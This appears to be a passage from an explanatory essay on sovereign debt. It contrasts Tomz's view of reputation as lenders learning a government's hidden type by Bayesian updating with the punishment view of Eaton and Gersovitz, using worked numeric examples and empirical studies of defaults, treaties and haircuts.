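# Reputation as observers learning about a state's underlying type

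## Two meanings of reputation: belief and punishment

A state's reputation is what others have come to believe about it from its conduct. Political scientists and economists use reputation to explain why governments keep promises that nobody can force them to keep. They have studied sovereign debt, the money that governments borrow, more closely than almost any other promise, partly because loans leave good records of the amount, the interest rate, the due date, and whether the government paid. In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, the political scientist Michael Tomz (2007) examined three centuries of such records and argued that investors treat a government's conduct as evidence of what kind of borrower it is. Much of the economic literature instead uses "reputation" to mean a penalty that lenders impose on a government that fails to pay. The two meanings lead to different expectations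 about what lenders do after a default.

### Why lending to a government is a hard case

When a company cannot pay its debts, a bankruptcy court divides its assets among its creditors, so the company cannot shed the debts and keep the assets. *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz 1981) points out that a government often can. A creditor may sue in the borrowing country's courts, but they may refuse the case, and a creditor who wins must still collect. Courts in the creditor's country often refuse too, under sovereign immunity, the doctrine that one state's courts do not judge another state. Creditors can sometimes seize assets, as in late 1979, when banks impounded balances that Iran held abroad and set them against its debts, but there is usually little to seize. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* describes the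 assets that most developing countries hold within creditors' reach as trivial compared with what these countries owe.

Force is not much of a substitute. Eaton and Gersovitz cite a 1929 review that found that even in the preceding decades, creditor countries rarely sent soldiers to collect debts. This is because the whole country bears the cost of an expedition, while only the bondholders gain.

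Governments pay most of what they owe. The Bank of Canada (2025) counted 86 governments in default in 2024, on about US$425 billion, or 0.4% of the world's public debt. Default here means any failure, full or partial, to pay on the agreed terms. The percentage makes governments look somewhat more reliable than they are, because world public debt includes the debts of rich states that hardly anyone expects to default. Emerging and frontier markets accounted for US$327 billion of the debt in default.

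Lenders also keep lending. According to the World Bank's *International Debt Report 2025* (2025), developing countries restructured $90 billion of external debt in 2024, more than in any year since 2010, yet bond investors put in $80 billion more that year than they took out in principal and interest. Venezuela's planned restructuring, described in Euronews' *Venezuela plans biggest debt restructuring in history after Maduro's fall* (2026), may be the largest ever if it goes ahead.

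### Reputation as a penalty

Most later models of sovereign debt build on Eaton and Gersovitz's explanation of why countries repay. Suppose a country's income swings between good years and bad ones, so it wants to borrow after a crop failure and repay out of the next good harvest. If it refuses to repay, lenders never lend to it again, and it has to get through every later crop failure without them. When the loan falls due, the government compares the repayment it would save by defaulting, which grows with the size of the loan, with the value of being able to borrow in future bad years. Lenders can make the same comparison, so they lend only up to the amount at which the two are equal. Eaton and Gersovitz call this amount the credit ceiling.

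It follows that if income varies predictably and lenders know the facts, the country never defaults, and the threat of exclusion only limits how much it can borrow. A country with unsteady income may be a safer borrower than one with steady income, because exclusion would hurt it more. This is no longer clear when the swings are unpredictable, since a run of bad years also makes paying more painful. A country that expects to grow rich and never borrow again has less reason to pay.

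A stripped-down lending game in Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, has the same logic and is easy to calculate. Each period a borrower needs one dollar for a project that returns 1 + R, and the lender wants 1 + r back. A borrower who repays keeps R − r and can borrow again. A borrower who runs off with the dollar has 1 now and nothing afterwards. Write δ for the value today of a dollar next period. Repaying for ever is then worth (R − r)/(1 − δ), and the borrower prefers it to running off if

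(R − r)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which is the same as δ ≥ 1 + r − R.

With a project return of 25% and an interest rate of 5%, δ must be at least 0.80. A borrower who values next year's dollar at 75 cents will keep the loan and default. If the return is instead 35% in good periods and 15% in bad ones, each equally likely, the average is still 25%, but the threshold rises to about 0.82. The borrower must now resist the temptation to default even in a bad period, when running the project honestly earns least.

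The lender in this game knows R, r and δ from the start, so it learns nothing from a default. In *Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt*, Cole, Dow and English (1989) made this their main complaint against Eaton and Gersovitz. Lenders in that theory already know the borrower's tastes with certainty, so they cut off credit because the theory requires a penalty, not because they have learned anything. Cole, Dow and English thought it strange that lenders should treat a borrower differently because of its history when the history "signals nothing about him".

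After a breach, lenders can sensibly refuse new loans even though they have learned nothing about the borrower's character. They expect the borrower to default on any new loan. The borrower expects no further credit whatever it does, so it has no reason to pay. Each expectation makes the other correct. Cabral calls this kind of arrangement a bootstrap mechanism.

Cabral distinguishes trust from reputation. Trust is expecting an agent "to do something", and repetition and the possibility of punishment support it. Reputation is believing an agent "to be something", and this belief changes with evidence. Benczur and Ilut (2014), in *Evidence for Relational Contracts in Sovereign Bank Lending*, note that the literature on sovereign risk often uses "reputation" to mean the retaliation, and they avoid the word altogether. Cabral's usage is better because it gives the two mechanisms separate names.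 Reputation here means only the belief. The punishment account is the view that states keep promises because others would punish a breach, whatever the breach reveals.

### Reputation as a belief

The belief is about the borrower's type, a lasting disposition, hidden from lenders, that affects whether the borrower keeps its commitments. In the model by Cole and his co-authors, some governments expect to lose office soon and care little about the future, while others expect to stay and want to protect their access to credit. Lenders have to infer a government's type from its conduct. Tomz uses three types of borrower, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

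Say that a reliable government defaults in 2% of years and an unreliable one in 20%. A lender who knows little about a particular government thinks it 80% likely to be reliable. This figure is the lender's prior, the probability before seeing the act. Then the government defaults. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability after seeing it. Take the chance that the government is reliable and defaults, and divide it by the chance of a default from either type:

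(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.016 / 0.056 ≈ 0.29.

One default has lowered the lender's confidence in the government from 80% to 29%. How fast confidence falls depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely one type is to default than the other. Here it is 0.20/0.02, or 10. Dividing the original odds of 4 to 1 in the government's favour by 10 leaves odds of 4 to 10.

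A payment changes the lender's belief much less than a default does, because both types of government usually pay. A reliable government pays in 98% of years and an unreliable one in 80%, a ratio of only about 1.2, so one payment raises the lender's belief that the government is reliable from 80% to 83%. After ten payments in a row, the lender is about 97% sure. A default then does far less damage, lowering the belief to 75% instead of the 29% it would reach without that record.

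The calculation assumes that each type has a fixed chance of default and does not adjust its conduct to impress anyone. Real governments know that lenders are watching, which makes the inference much more complicated. The calculation also assumes that lenders know the two default rates, but no actual lender knows them this precisely. The direction and rough size of the change in belief still carry over to real lending, and each lender still makes that change individually. Lenders do not have to meet or agree on a sanction. Each one refuses the loan, or charges more for it, to avoid losing money.

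### Tomz's objections to punishment

Tomz criticizes two versions of the punishment account. In the first, repeat play, lenders punish a default by withholding later loans. In the second, issue linkage, lenders or their governments punish it outside lending, by restricting trade or sending gunboats.

In repeat play, lenders may lack a motive to punish a default. Lenders are many and scattered, and a default usually hurts only some of them. A bank that lost nothing has little reason to refuse a profitable loan to punish a default on other lenders, and an embargo fails if a few such banks lend. Eaton and Gersovitz themselves report mixed experience. The creditors of Brazil and Argentina formed clubs in the 1950s and strictly limited both countries' trade credit, but the United States had trouble holding together a credit embargo on Chile between 1970 and 1972.

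The objection is strong against a lenders' boycott, where each member gives up a good loan for the sake of the group. It is weaker against the bootstrap mechanism, where an outsider declines because he expects to lose his own money. But under that mechanism, the borrower and a new lender would both gain by agreeing to forget the past and start again, and if neither has learned anything bad about the other, it is hard to see what stops them. Kletzer and Wright offer one answer in a model that Benczur and Ilut summarise. When a newcomer undercuts the penalty, the other lenders respond by "cheating the cheater", which gives the older loans a kind of priority. The model shows that a penalty can survive competition, but whether lenders have behaved this way is an empirical question.

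Issue linkage also raises a problem of motive, because a government that blocks trade with a defaulter hurts its own importers and exporters to benefit bondholders. Tomz found surprisingly little evidence that creditors had compelled payment through military threats, trade sanctions or collusion to deny new loans.

His second objection comes from earlier historians, who had found that creditors seemed to ignore repayment records. If they did, defaulters got credit on much the same terms as everyone else, and the threat of punishment would not have deterred default. This is a serious problem for the punishment account, and also for the learning account, since lenders who learn from conduct should pay attention to it.

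The learning account can partly explain why lenders might treat defaulters and payers almost alike after a world slump. Suppose that half of all reliable governments default in the slump, as do 60% of unreliable ones. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2. A default lowers the lender's estimated probability that the borrower is reliable from 80% to 77%, while a payment raises it to 83%, so a lender who treated the two borrowers almost alike would be reading the evidence correctly. Defenders of punishment can make a similar argument, because Eaton and Gersovitz allow for lenders who refinance a country through a bad year without excluding it. Equal treatment after a slump is therefore only weak evidence against either account. It would be much stronger evidence against both if the default had happened in good times.

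Exclusion may also be too mild a punishment to explain why governments repay. Bolton, Gulati and Panizza (2022), in *Sovereign Debt Puzzles*, report that in quantitative versions of the Eaton and Gersovitz model, reputation in the penalty sense (continued access to credit) supports on its own only debts close to zero, far below what governments owe. This is because an excluded country in the model suffers only uneven consumption, which reduces its welfare only slightly. Later modellers added a loss of national output after default, which lets the model support more debt, though the cause of the loss is unclear. Learning does not obviously support more debt than exclusion does. Benczur and Ilut cite a 2005 calculation by Alfaro and Kanczuk, who found that the wish to avoid revealing one's type is also too weak, on its own, to sustain sovereign debt.

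### What each account implies after a default

Belief and punishment can each explain why lenders charge a government more after it defaults, or refuse to lend to it at all. In the model of Cole and his co-authors, lenders who see a default conclude that the government is short-sighted, and they refuse new loans until enough time has passed that a different type of government has probably taken over. To an outside observer, this refusal looks just like an embargo imposed as punishment.

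The accounts differ in how the price of the new loan compares with its risk. Eaton and Gersovitz's rule for a lender who cares only about average returns is that the probability of repayment times the amount due should equal what a safe loan would bring. The earlier two-type example can illustrate this rule, with a safe interest rate of 5% and, for simplicity, a one-year loan on which the lender loses everything in a default.

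| | Chance of default | Interest rate that covers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the default | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| After the default | 14.9% | 23.3% |

The spread, the extra interest above the safe rate, triples from about 6 percentage points to about 18. The borrower pays much more, but this is not a penalty, because at 23.3% the lender still earns 5% on average, and a lender who charged more would lose the business to a rival. Benczur and Ilut call such terms "actuarially fair". Under pure learning, a past default should matter only by changing what investors expect about future defaults and how much they would recover.

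Under punishment the borrower pays more than the fair rate. At 28%, for example, the lender would earn about 9% on average, and the extra 4 points are a surplus that the risk does not explain. Benczur and Ilut treat this surplus as the sign of punishment. Eaton and Gersovitz warn that a higher rate cannot deter a government that does not intend to pay it, so this kind of penalty works only on borrowers who will repay in at least some circumstances. They also note that lenders who dislike risk will ask for more than the fair rate even when they are not punishing anyone. A surplus after default could therefore come from risk aversion instead of punishment, and a test has to separate the two as well as estimate a risk that nobody observes directly.

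## Tomz's theory of how lenders judge governments

Tomz starts from the kind of model that Eaton and Gersovitz built and changes two of its assumptions. Tomz and Wright (2013), in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, describe the version that has since become standard, in which exclusion need not be permanent. In each period after a default, there is a fixed chance that lenders will readmit the country and write off what it owed. The timing is random because these lenders, like those in Eaton and Gersovitz's model, already know the country's preferences.

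In Tomz's theory, lenders do not know these preferences, a situation economists call incomplete information. The preferences can also change, usually because the country's politics have changed. The legal scholar Blanchard notes in *Courts as Information Intermediaries* that most theories of borrower reputation treat the state as a single actor with an endless future, although actual governments come and go. Lenders in Tomz's theory therefore have to work out what sort of borrower they are dealing with and keep reassessing their judgment.

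### The three types

Tomz sorts borrowers by how much hardship they will accept to keep paying. Stalwarts pay in good times and bad, fair-weathers pay in good times but default when the economy turns down, and lemons may default even in good times, when they could easily pay. Rich and poor countries alike can be stalwarts or lemons, because the types describe willingness to pay rather than wealth.

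It is useful to think of a lemon as a government that pays when paying is convenient, so that lenders can mistake it for something better. Blanchard summarises the scheme more starkly, with lemons that always default. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody would knowingly lend to a lemon, and that one payment would prove a borrower was not one.

Governments have behaved in all three ways. Tomz and Wright (2007), in *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?*, compared defaults with economic output from 1820 to 2004 and found a surprisingly weak link. Some countries defaulted in slumps, others kept paying through severe shocks, and others defaulted while their economies were doing well. Blanchard cites the same research for the figure that a third of defaults happen in good times. A theory in which governments default only when times are hard would therefore miss many defaults. This evidence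 does not prove that governments have lasting types, however, since a single default in a boom might have had a passing cause.

### Reading a payment or a default against the times

Lenders can see whether a government paid and roughly what state its economy was in. An example with three types of government and invented numbers shows how they can combine the two. The first row gives what lenders believe about a government they have never dealt with, and the other rows give the chance that each type pays.

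| | Stalwart | Fair-weather | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chance of paying in good times | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Chance of paying in bad times | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Suppose the government defaults in good times. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each type's prior by its chance of default, which gives 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006 for the stalwart, 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 for the fair-weather type and 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 for the lemon. These add up to 0.151, so the lenders' belief that the government is a lemon rises from 0.20 to 0.12/0.151, or 0.79. The same steps give the other rows below.

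| What lenders see | Stalwart | Fair-weather | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in good times | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Payment in bad times | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Default in bad times | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Default in good times | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.79 |

A default nearly rules out a stalwart in any economic conditions, but the conditions affect which other type lenders infer. After a default in a slump, they think the government is probably a fair-weather, a borrower they can lend to at a price. After a default in a boom, they think it is probably a lemon. A payment in good times mostly makes a lemon less likely and does little to distinguish a stalwart from a fair-weather, because both nearly always pay then. A payment in a slump more than doubles the probability lenders assign to the government being a stalwart.

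Lenders who could not observe the economy would learn much less from a default. If one year in five is bad and they know only that a government defaulted, they put the chance that it is a lemon at 57%. That is too high if the government defaulted in a slump and too low if it defaulted in a boom. A defaulting government therefore has an incentive to blame hard times, and lenders have to check whether the claim is true. The press, rating agencies and the International Monetary Fund all report on defaults, but Blanchard still considers the cost of monitoring borrowers and verifying such information the greatest obstacle to reputation working well in this market.

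The idea that lenders care why a government defaulted is older than Tomz's book. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (Grossman and Van Huyck, 1988) treated a sovereign loan as partly an insurance policy. Both sides understand that the borrower will pay less if a recognisable disaster strikes, and the lender collects more in ordinary years to compensate. A default in such a disaster is excusable because it falls within this implicit agreement, while repudiation falls outside it. Tomz's lenders are less generous. In the example, a default in a slump cuts the probability they assign to the government being a stalwart from 0.30 to 0.05, because a stalwart would probably have found the money.

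### Why only surprises change a reputation

In Tomz's account, countries climb or descend a "reputational ladder" by acting contrary to what investors expected of them. Expected actions change lenders' beliefs less because a lender's belief before the government acts is an average of the beliefs it would hold after a payment and after a default, weighted by how likely each is. In the example, lenders in good times give the new government an 85% chance of paying, so the belief after a payment makes up 85% of the average and must be close to the original belief. A payment can move at most 15 percentage points of probability between the types, and here it moves about 11. A default, which lenders thought only 15% likely, can move up to 85 points, and here it moves about 59.

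The same act can therefore badly damage one government's reputation and barely change another's. Suppose two countries default in the same slump. Lenders were 90% sure that the first was a fair-weather and 90% sure that the second was a stalwart, and in each case they split the remaining 10% evenly between the other two types. Given the chances of payment above, the default leaves them 92% sure that the first is a fair-weather but only 52% sure that the second is a stalwart. An unexpected payment can likewise improve a reputation. If lenders were 90% sure that a country was a lemon and it paid through the slump, they would then be only 43% sure.

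The rule that expected acts don't change beliefs holds only if each type always behaves the same way in the same conditions. If each type's behavior is only probable, as in the example, expected acts still change beliefs slightly, and these changes add up over many years.

An act can also be surprising without being informative. Gill mentions in *Rethinking sovereign default* that the US Treasury missed payments to some small investors in April and May 1979, after Congress was slow to pass debt-ceiling legislation and the Treasury ran into operational problems. To the extent that the cause was clerical, a stalwart was about as likely to miss the payments as a lemon. Lenders reasoning as Tomz describes would then learn little about the government's type, even if the missed payments surprised them.

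When a government acts out of character, lenders may have misjudged it all along, or its type may have changed. The possibility of change matters most for borrowers with long records. After ten payments in good times, the chance of a lemon in the example is practically zero. If the country then defaults in good times, lenders who think types are fixed still put the chance of a lemon below 0.1%, and conclude that a decent borrower has had a mishap. If they had instead allowed a 5% chance that a political upheaval had just replaced the government with one drawn from the same pool as any newcomer, the same default would raise the chance of a lemon to 14%.

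Allowing for political change makes the theory more realistic but also easier to abuse. Anyone can explain a default the theory didn't predict by saying afterwards that the government's type must have changed. That explanation is useful only if there is evidence of the political change other than the default, such as an election or a coup that lenders could have noticed at the time.

### New borrowers, seasoned borrowers and crises

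Eaton and Gersovitz's rule for a fair loan turns these beliefs into prices. As Tomz and Wright wrote it in 2013, lenders will pay

(1 − π)/(1 + r)

today for a promise of one dollar next period, where π is the chance of default and r is the safe interest rate. Let r be 5% and let one year in five be bad. A stalwart then pays in 96.4% of years, a fair-weather in 82% and a lemon in 33%. Lenders weight these chances by their current beliefs. A perfectly safe promise of $100 would sell for $95.

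| The government's record | Price of its promise to pay $100 next year |
|---|---|
| None | $73 |
| One payment in good times | $78 |
| Three payments in good times | $83 |
| Ten payments in good times | $84 |
| One payment in bad times | $86 |
| One default in bad times | $63 |
| One default in good times | $42 |

Only the order of the rows matters here. The discounts are much deeper than in real markets because the invented default rates are high and lenders in the example recover nothing after a default.

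A new borrower gets worse terms than one that has been paying for some time. If lenders knew a newcomer was a stalwart, they would pay $92 for its promise, and if they knew it was a lemon, they would pay $31. Since they cannot tell, they offer both $73, so stalwarts get less because some newcomers are lemons. This prediction is useful because a newcomer has not broken any promise, so the higher rate cannot be a punishment. The standard model does not make this prediction. Barrett states in a University of Chicago dissertation that, in standard theory, a country's past defaults do not affect its cost of borrowing once its present economic conditions are taken into account.

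The premium shrinks as the country builds up a record, quickly at first and then hardly at all. Three payments in good times raise the price from $73 to $83, and the next seven add only another dollar or so. The early payments remove the suspicion that the country is a lemon. After that, lenders mainly want to know whether it would pay in a slump, and they learn very little about that from more good years. Amador and Phelan, in *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, find a similar levelling-off in a model where a government's hidden type switches between one that cannot default and one that can. The government's reputation reaches its highest level at a "graduation date", a finite time after its last default.

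This is why a payment in a slump improves a government's reputation more than a payment in good times. A stalwart is three times as likely as a fair-weather to pay in a slump, but only about 1.03 times as likely to pay in good times. About 35 payments in good times would shift the odds between the two types as far as one payment in a slump. In the table, a newcomer that has paid once in a slump borrows on better terms than one that has paid for ten good years. Tomz reports that the historical record strongly supports his theory.

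Diamond's *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* had earlier modelled how borrowers slowly build a reputation in debt markets generally. When a large share of new borrowers are bad, a good reputation takes time to become worth protecting. New borrowers are then the most tempted to misbehave and the most likely to need costly safeguards, such as restrictive clauses in their bonds or close monitoring by a bank. When few borrowers are bad, concern for reputation can restrain new borrowers from the start. The premium on new borrowers should therefore be larger when lenders have reason to think that many of the governments entering the market are lemons.

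Three types are enough to produce these patterns, but may not be enough to get their size right. Barrett's model also has a hidden type, the cost a government suffers immediately when it defaults, and it produces high spreads after a default only because this cost can take any value in a continuous range. Tomz's labels are best read as three regions on such a scale. A lender who believed in only three kinds of government would see a sharp difference between borrowers just on either side of a boundary.

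### Why a government pays without a lenders' cartel

At the prices in the table, a government that wants new loans also has a reason to repay its old ones. Suppose a newcomer in good times owes $5 billion today and wants to raise $10 billion straight afterwards, to be repaid in a year. If it pays its debt, lenders give it $78 for each $100 it promises, so it has to promise $12.7 billion. If it defaults, they give it $42, and it has to promise $24.1 billion. Defaulting saves $5 billion now but adds about $11.3 billion to next year's bill. A government that means to repay the new loan will therefore pay the old debt, unless it cares very little about next year.

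This works without lenders joining in a punishment, because a lender who ignored the default and still paid $78 would get back only $44 on average. Few finance ministers would promise to repay $24 billion to borrow $10 billion, so the country may stay out of the market. Blanchard interprets the evidence on lost market access this way, with each investor finding the borrower too risky at any interest rate the borrower would accept.

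Blanchard makes a similar point about the Maghribi traders, medieval merchants whom economists often cite as a group that kept its members honest by shunning cheats. A merchant with a bad name would have suffered even without being shunned, because fewer people would have dealt with him and those who did could have asked for better terms. The network had to supply news, and the traders' letters were full of details that others could check, such as prices on particular dates and the arrivals of ships.

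The incentive to pay is weaker in a slump, even though paying then improves lenders' opinion of the government more. With the same debt and borrowing plans, a government that pays in bad times has to promise to repay $11.7 billion next year, while one that defaults has to promise $15.8 billion. Default adds only $4.1 billion to next year's repayment, less than the $5 billion it saves, because lenders attribute much of the default to the slump. The government would default even if it cared as much about next year as about this one. It behaves like a fair-weather government, paying in good times and defaulting in bad, only because of how lenders will interpret its actions. A government that expected to borrow on this scale for several more years would lose more by defaulting and might pay even in the slump.

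A lemon that plans to default again cares how much cash it can raise, even though it does not mind what it has to promise. Each $100 it promises raises $42 after a default in good times and $78 after a payment, so even a lemon has some reason to pay for a while. If lemons do pay for this reason, the 40% chance of payment in the example is too low, and lenders learn less from a payment than the table suggests.

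The example also leaves out how the price of a loan affects the government's ability to repay it. A country with a bad reputation has to promise larger repayments, which may themselves push it into default. Fourakis (2022) raises this possibility and points out that it would produce the same pattern in the data as a default that damaged the country's reputation. The theory can accommodate this feedback, but the chance that a given type of government repays then depends partly on what lenders already believe about that government.

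Lenders may not all draw the same conclusion from a default. Gill faults Tomz for assuming that the market reacts uniformly, and cites Lienau's research on the Soviet repudiation of 1918 and the Ecuadorian default of 2008, in which creditors responded in very different ways. This weakens the theory only to a limited extent. Disagreement among lenders makes a default less costly, because a government can borrow from whoever thinks best of it. But those lenders are still risking their own money, and they too will charge more if the default has lowered their opinion of the government.

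Gersovitz (2009), in *A Review of Michael Tomz's Reputation and International Cooperation*, summarizes the book's historical argument as being that debtor countries sought a reputation for compliance so that they could borrow again. Tomz accepts, in a passage Gill quotes, that governments may therefore prefer to default when the costs of servicing the debt "outweigh the benefits of future credit". Gill gives the example of Britain's war debts to the United States. In the 1930s the British government moved from trying to restructure them to repudiating them, as it came to doubt that a settlement would bring much in return.

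## Which acts reveal a government's type

Besides whether a government pays, lenders see how much it borrows, which figures it publishes, which treaties it signs and how hard it bargains after a default. They can weigh each of these acts as they weigh a default, by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one type of government would do it divided by the probability that the other type would. An act with a ratio of 1 reveals nothing about the government's type, and an act reveals more the further its ratio is from 1.

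### What moves the ratio

A painful act reveals a government's type only if the pain deters one type more than the other, though people often treat the pain itself as the measure of sincerity. If every government in trouble would pass an austerity budget to get a loan, observers learn nothing about a government's type when it passes one. But if only a government that expects to be in office for years would find the loan worth the pain, observers can infer from the budget that the government expects to last.

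Whether the government had a choice matters for a similar reason. A treasury with no foreign currency left cannot pay foreign bondholders, whoever runs it, so observers learn little about the government's type from the missed payment. They may learn much more from the spending that emptied the treasury.

The outcome is harder to predict when a government knows that lenders are watching. An unreliable government then has a reason to behave well, which brings the ratio closer to 1, but a reliable government also has a reason to behave better than it otherwise would, to set itself apart. Fourakis (2025), in *Sovereign Default and Government Reputation*, compares the two effects in a model fitted mainly to Argentina, with a "responsible" and an "irresponsible" type. When lenders know the type, the responsible government owes on average 21% of GDP and the irresponsible one 27%. When lenders have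 to infer it, the figures are 17% and 26%. Both types owe less when they are being judged, but the responsible one's debt falls more, so the gap between them widens from 6 to 9 percentage points.

When a government hides an act from lenders, it isn't acting to impress them, but they also see the act less clearly. Morelli and Moretti (2022), in *Information Frictions, Reputation, and Sovereign Spreads*, model a government that may secretly understate inflation. Lenders estimate the understatement with an error, and conclude that the government is lying if the estimate passes a threshold. With the values fitted to Argentina, the error has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points a quarter and the threshold is 2.8 points. Lenders would then conclude that an honest government is lying in about 0.5% of quarters, and that one understating inflation by 2 points is lying in about 23%, which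 is about 43 times as often. If the error were twice as large, the figures would be 10% and 36%, and the ratio would drop to 3.5, so lenders could learn far less from the same understatement.

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal, in his sense, is a statement or gesture that gets its meaning from convention, such as a promise to pay or a finance minister's speech about discipline. A deceiver can send one as easily as an honest government can, so on its own it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An index is conduct, such as running a budget deficit, that observers believe is tied to what an actor can do or wants to do and is therefore hard to fake.

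The words "observers believe" matter because a government that learns which indices lenders rely on can try to manipulate them. Lenders could treat Argentina's official inflation rate as a measurement until the government began tampering with it. After that, it was only a statement, and lenders had to look at private price data instead. Economists use "signal" more broadly than Jervis did, and include acts that are credible because a deceiver would lose too much by taking them. Many of their signals are closer to his indices.

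### Breaches that circumstances excuse

A default reveals less in hard times. Grossman and Van Huyck model the extreme case, in which a default in recognisably bad times gives lenders no reason to think worse of the borrower. In the equilibrium described in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, governments sometimes make such excusable defaults but never repudiate a debt, because they would lose more by losing their reputation for trustworthiness than they would save by repudiating.

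Grossman and Van Huyck built the theory to fit three observations: defaults come in identifiably bad times, they are usually partial, and the country can usually borrow again soon afterwards. Tomz and Wright later found defaults in good times, which weakens the first observation. Cole and colleagues objected that an outsider cannot tell what counts as a default under an implicit contract. For example, a government that pays half may be breaking the unwritten agreement or keeping it.

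Edwards (2015), in *Sovereign Default, Debt Restructuring, and Recovery Rates*, tested the idea on 180 defaults, in which creditors recovered from less than 10% to more than 90% of their claims. Countries that had suffered worse shocks tended to impose larger haircuts, which Edwards reads as support for Grossman and Van Huyck. This shows that payment depends on circumstances, but not that lenders forgive, because governments that paid whatever they could afford would produce the same pattern. Testing whether lenders forgive requires looking at the terms they offer afterwards.

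Lenders may also care how a government behaves during default. According to *How to Restructure Sovereign Debt* (2019), the lasting damage to a country's credit may well depend on whether the market thinks it behaved fairly. Creditors may resent a restructuring that they find needlessly coercive or that takes more from them than the crisis requires. A slump can explain why a government asked for relief, but it may not explain the amount.

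In Fourakis's model, a shared disaster makes high spreads weaker evidence that a government is irresponsible. In ordinary times, responsible governments make up only 2.8% of the countries whose spreads are at least 5 percentage points. If a shock like Covid forces every country to borrow an extra 8% of GDP, that share rises to 30%.

### Signing a treaty

States generally comply with the treaties they sign. A treaty may constrain them, because breaching it would harm them, or it may screen them, because the governments that sign are mostly those that already meant to comply. If it screens them, a signature is evidence of type, even though any government can sign a treaty and a signature therefore looks like a signal in Jervis's sense.

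von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined this question with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions such as imports. They cannot formally withdraw, and the Fund does not directly reward signing or punish refusal. The political scientist Beth Simmons had argued in 2000 that governments sign in order to gain credibility with markets, since a breach would then hurt their reputation. With a range of conditions held constant, Simmons found signatories up to 27% less likely than other members to restrict payments.

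Von Stein used Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), and non-signatories in 76% (1,326 of 1,746). But much of the change in conduct came before states signed. Among states that later signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before signing. Once von Stein controlled for observable conditions, states in those four years behaved no differently from states that had already signed.

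Governments behaved best in the year they signed, but this reveals little, because the Fund has generally not let members sign while they still had restrictions. Von Stein then estimated a model that allows for unobserved reasons to sign, such as a government's commitment to sound policy. These reasons also made governments more likely to comply, and the treaty itself appeared to add little constraint.

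Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence of screening is not evidence against constraint. They also objected to von Stein's estimator, which they considered statistically inconsistent and too dependent on strong assumptions about how the unobserved factors are distributed. They instead matched comparable cases before estimating the effect, and got results close to Simmons's original ones.

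Simmons and Hopkins are right on the logical point, but matching does not settle the empirical one, because it makes states comparable only on what researchers have measured. Von Stein's concern is political will, which nobody has measured. Von Stein's method does address political will, but it relies on assumptions that Simmons and Hopkins reject. Eight years later, Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, still saw significant limitations in the methods researchers had used for this problem.

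A lender who only wants a forecast doesn't need to know whether the treaty constrains governments, since signatories restrict payments less often in either case. But if the treaty does constrain them, unreliable governments will comply too, and lenders can learn less about a government's type from years of compliance. Lenders may also learn little from the signature itself, because governments had often lifted their restrictions openly before signing.

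### The size of the haircut

For a long time researchers recorded a country's credit history as a yes or a no: it had defaulted or it hadn't. Most of them found that a default had little effect on later borrowing. Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2013, suspected that the yes-or-no measure was hiding the effect. They collected the terms of all 180 restructurings with foreign banks and bondholders between 1970 and 2010, in 68 countries, and calculated what creditors had lost in each:

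haircut = 1 − (present value of the new debt ÷ present value of the old debt).

Present value is what future payments are worth today. Cruces and Trebesch discounted the old and new debts at the interest rate the country faced just after the exchange. If creditors gave up bonds worth $100 and received bonds worth $63, the haircut was 37%, which is the average in their data. Half of the haircuts were below 23% or above 53%. A yes-or-no measure of default groups a government that took a tenth of its creditors' money with one that took most of it.

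They then related monthly bond spreads in 47 countries to haircuts over the preceding seven years, controlling for fixed differences between countries and between years. A haircut 22 percentage points (one standard deviation) larger was associated with spreads 1.5 percentage points higher in the first year after the restructuring and 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth years. It was also associated with a 50% lower likelihood of returning to the capital markets in any given year.

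The timing of the effect is less certain than its existence. Fourakis reports from the published version that the size of the haircut made almost no difference to spreads in the first two or three years and mattered only after that. One explanation, from Fourakis's model, is that an irresponsible government reveals itself just after a restructuring by borrowing fast, so the haircut adds little information. Later the responsible government catches up in debt, and the two become hard to tell apart by their borrowing. The old haircut then helps lenders distinguish them, because a government that suffers less from being in default can hold out longer and get more relief.

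Cruces and Trebesch describe the higher spreads as a punishment, but their regressions cannot distinguish punishment from learning. Their result also fits poorly with Edwards's. If larger haircuts follow worse shocks and lenders fully excuse those shocks, larger haircuts should not lead to higher spreads. Lenders may be reacting to the part of a haircut that the shock does not explain, or they may expect the shock to last. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) now gives researchers more cases to study, covering 327 restructurings over 200 years.

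### Borrowing before a default

Lenders do not have to wait for a default to learn about a government. Fourakis tested whether they learn from budgets, using the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against default. These prices imply a chance of default for each of the next five years. Fourakis compared them with IMF forecasts for 78 countries from 2010 to 2019 and estimated an equation of this form:

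change in the log odds of a future default = β × change in the forecasts for that future year + γ × this year's surprises.

A surprise is the difference between this year's outcome and the IMF's forecast from a year earlier. An unexpectedly large deficit raises future debt, and the β term accounts for this. If lenders learned nothing else from the deficit, γ would be zero.

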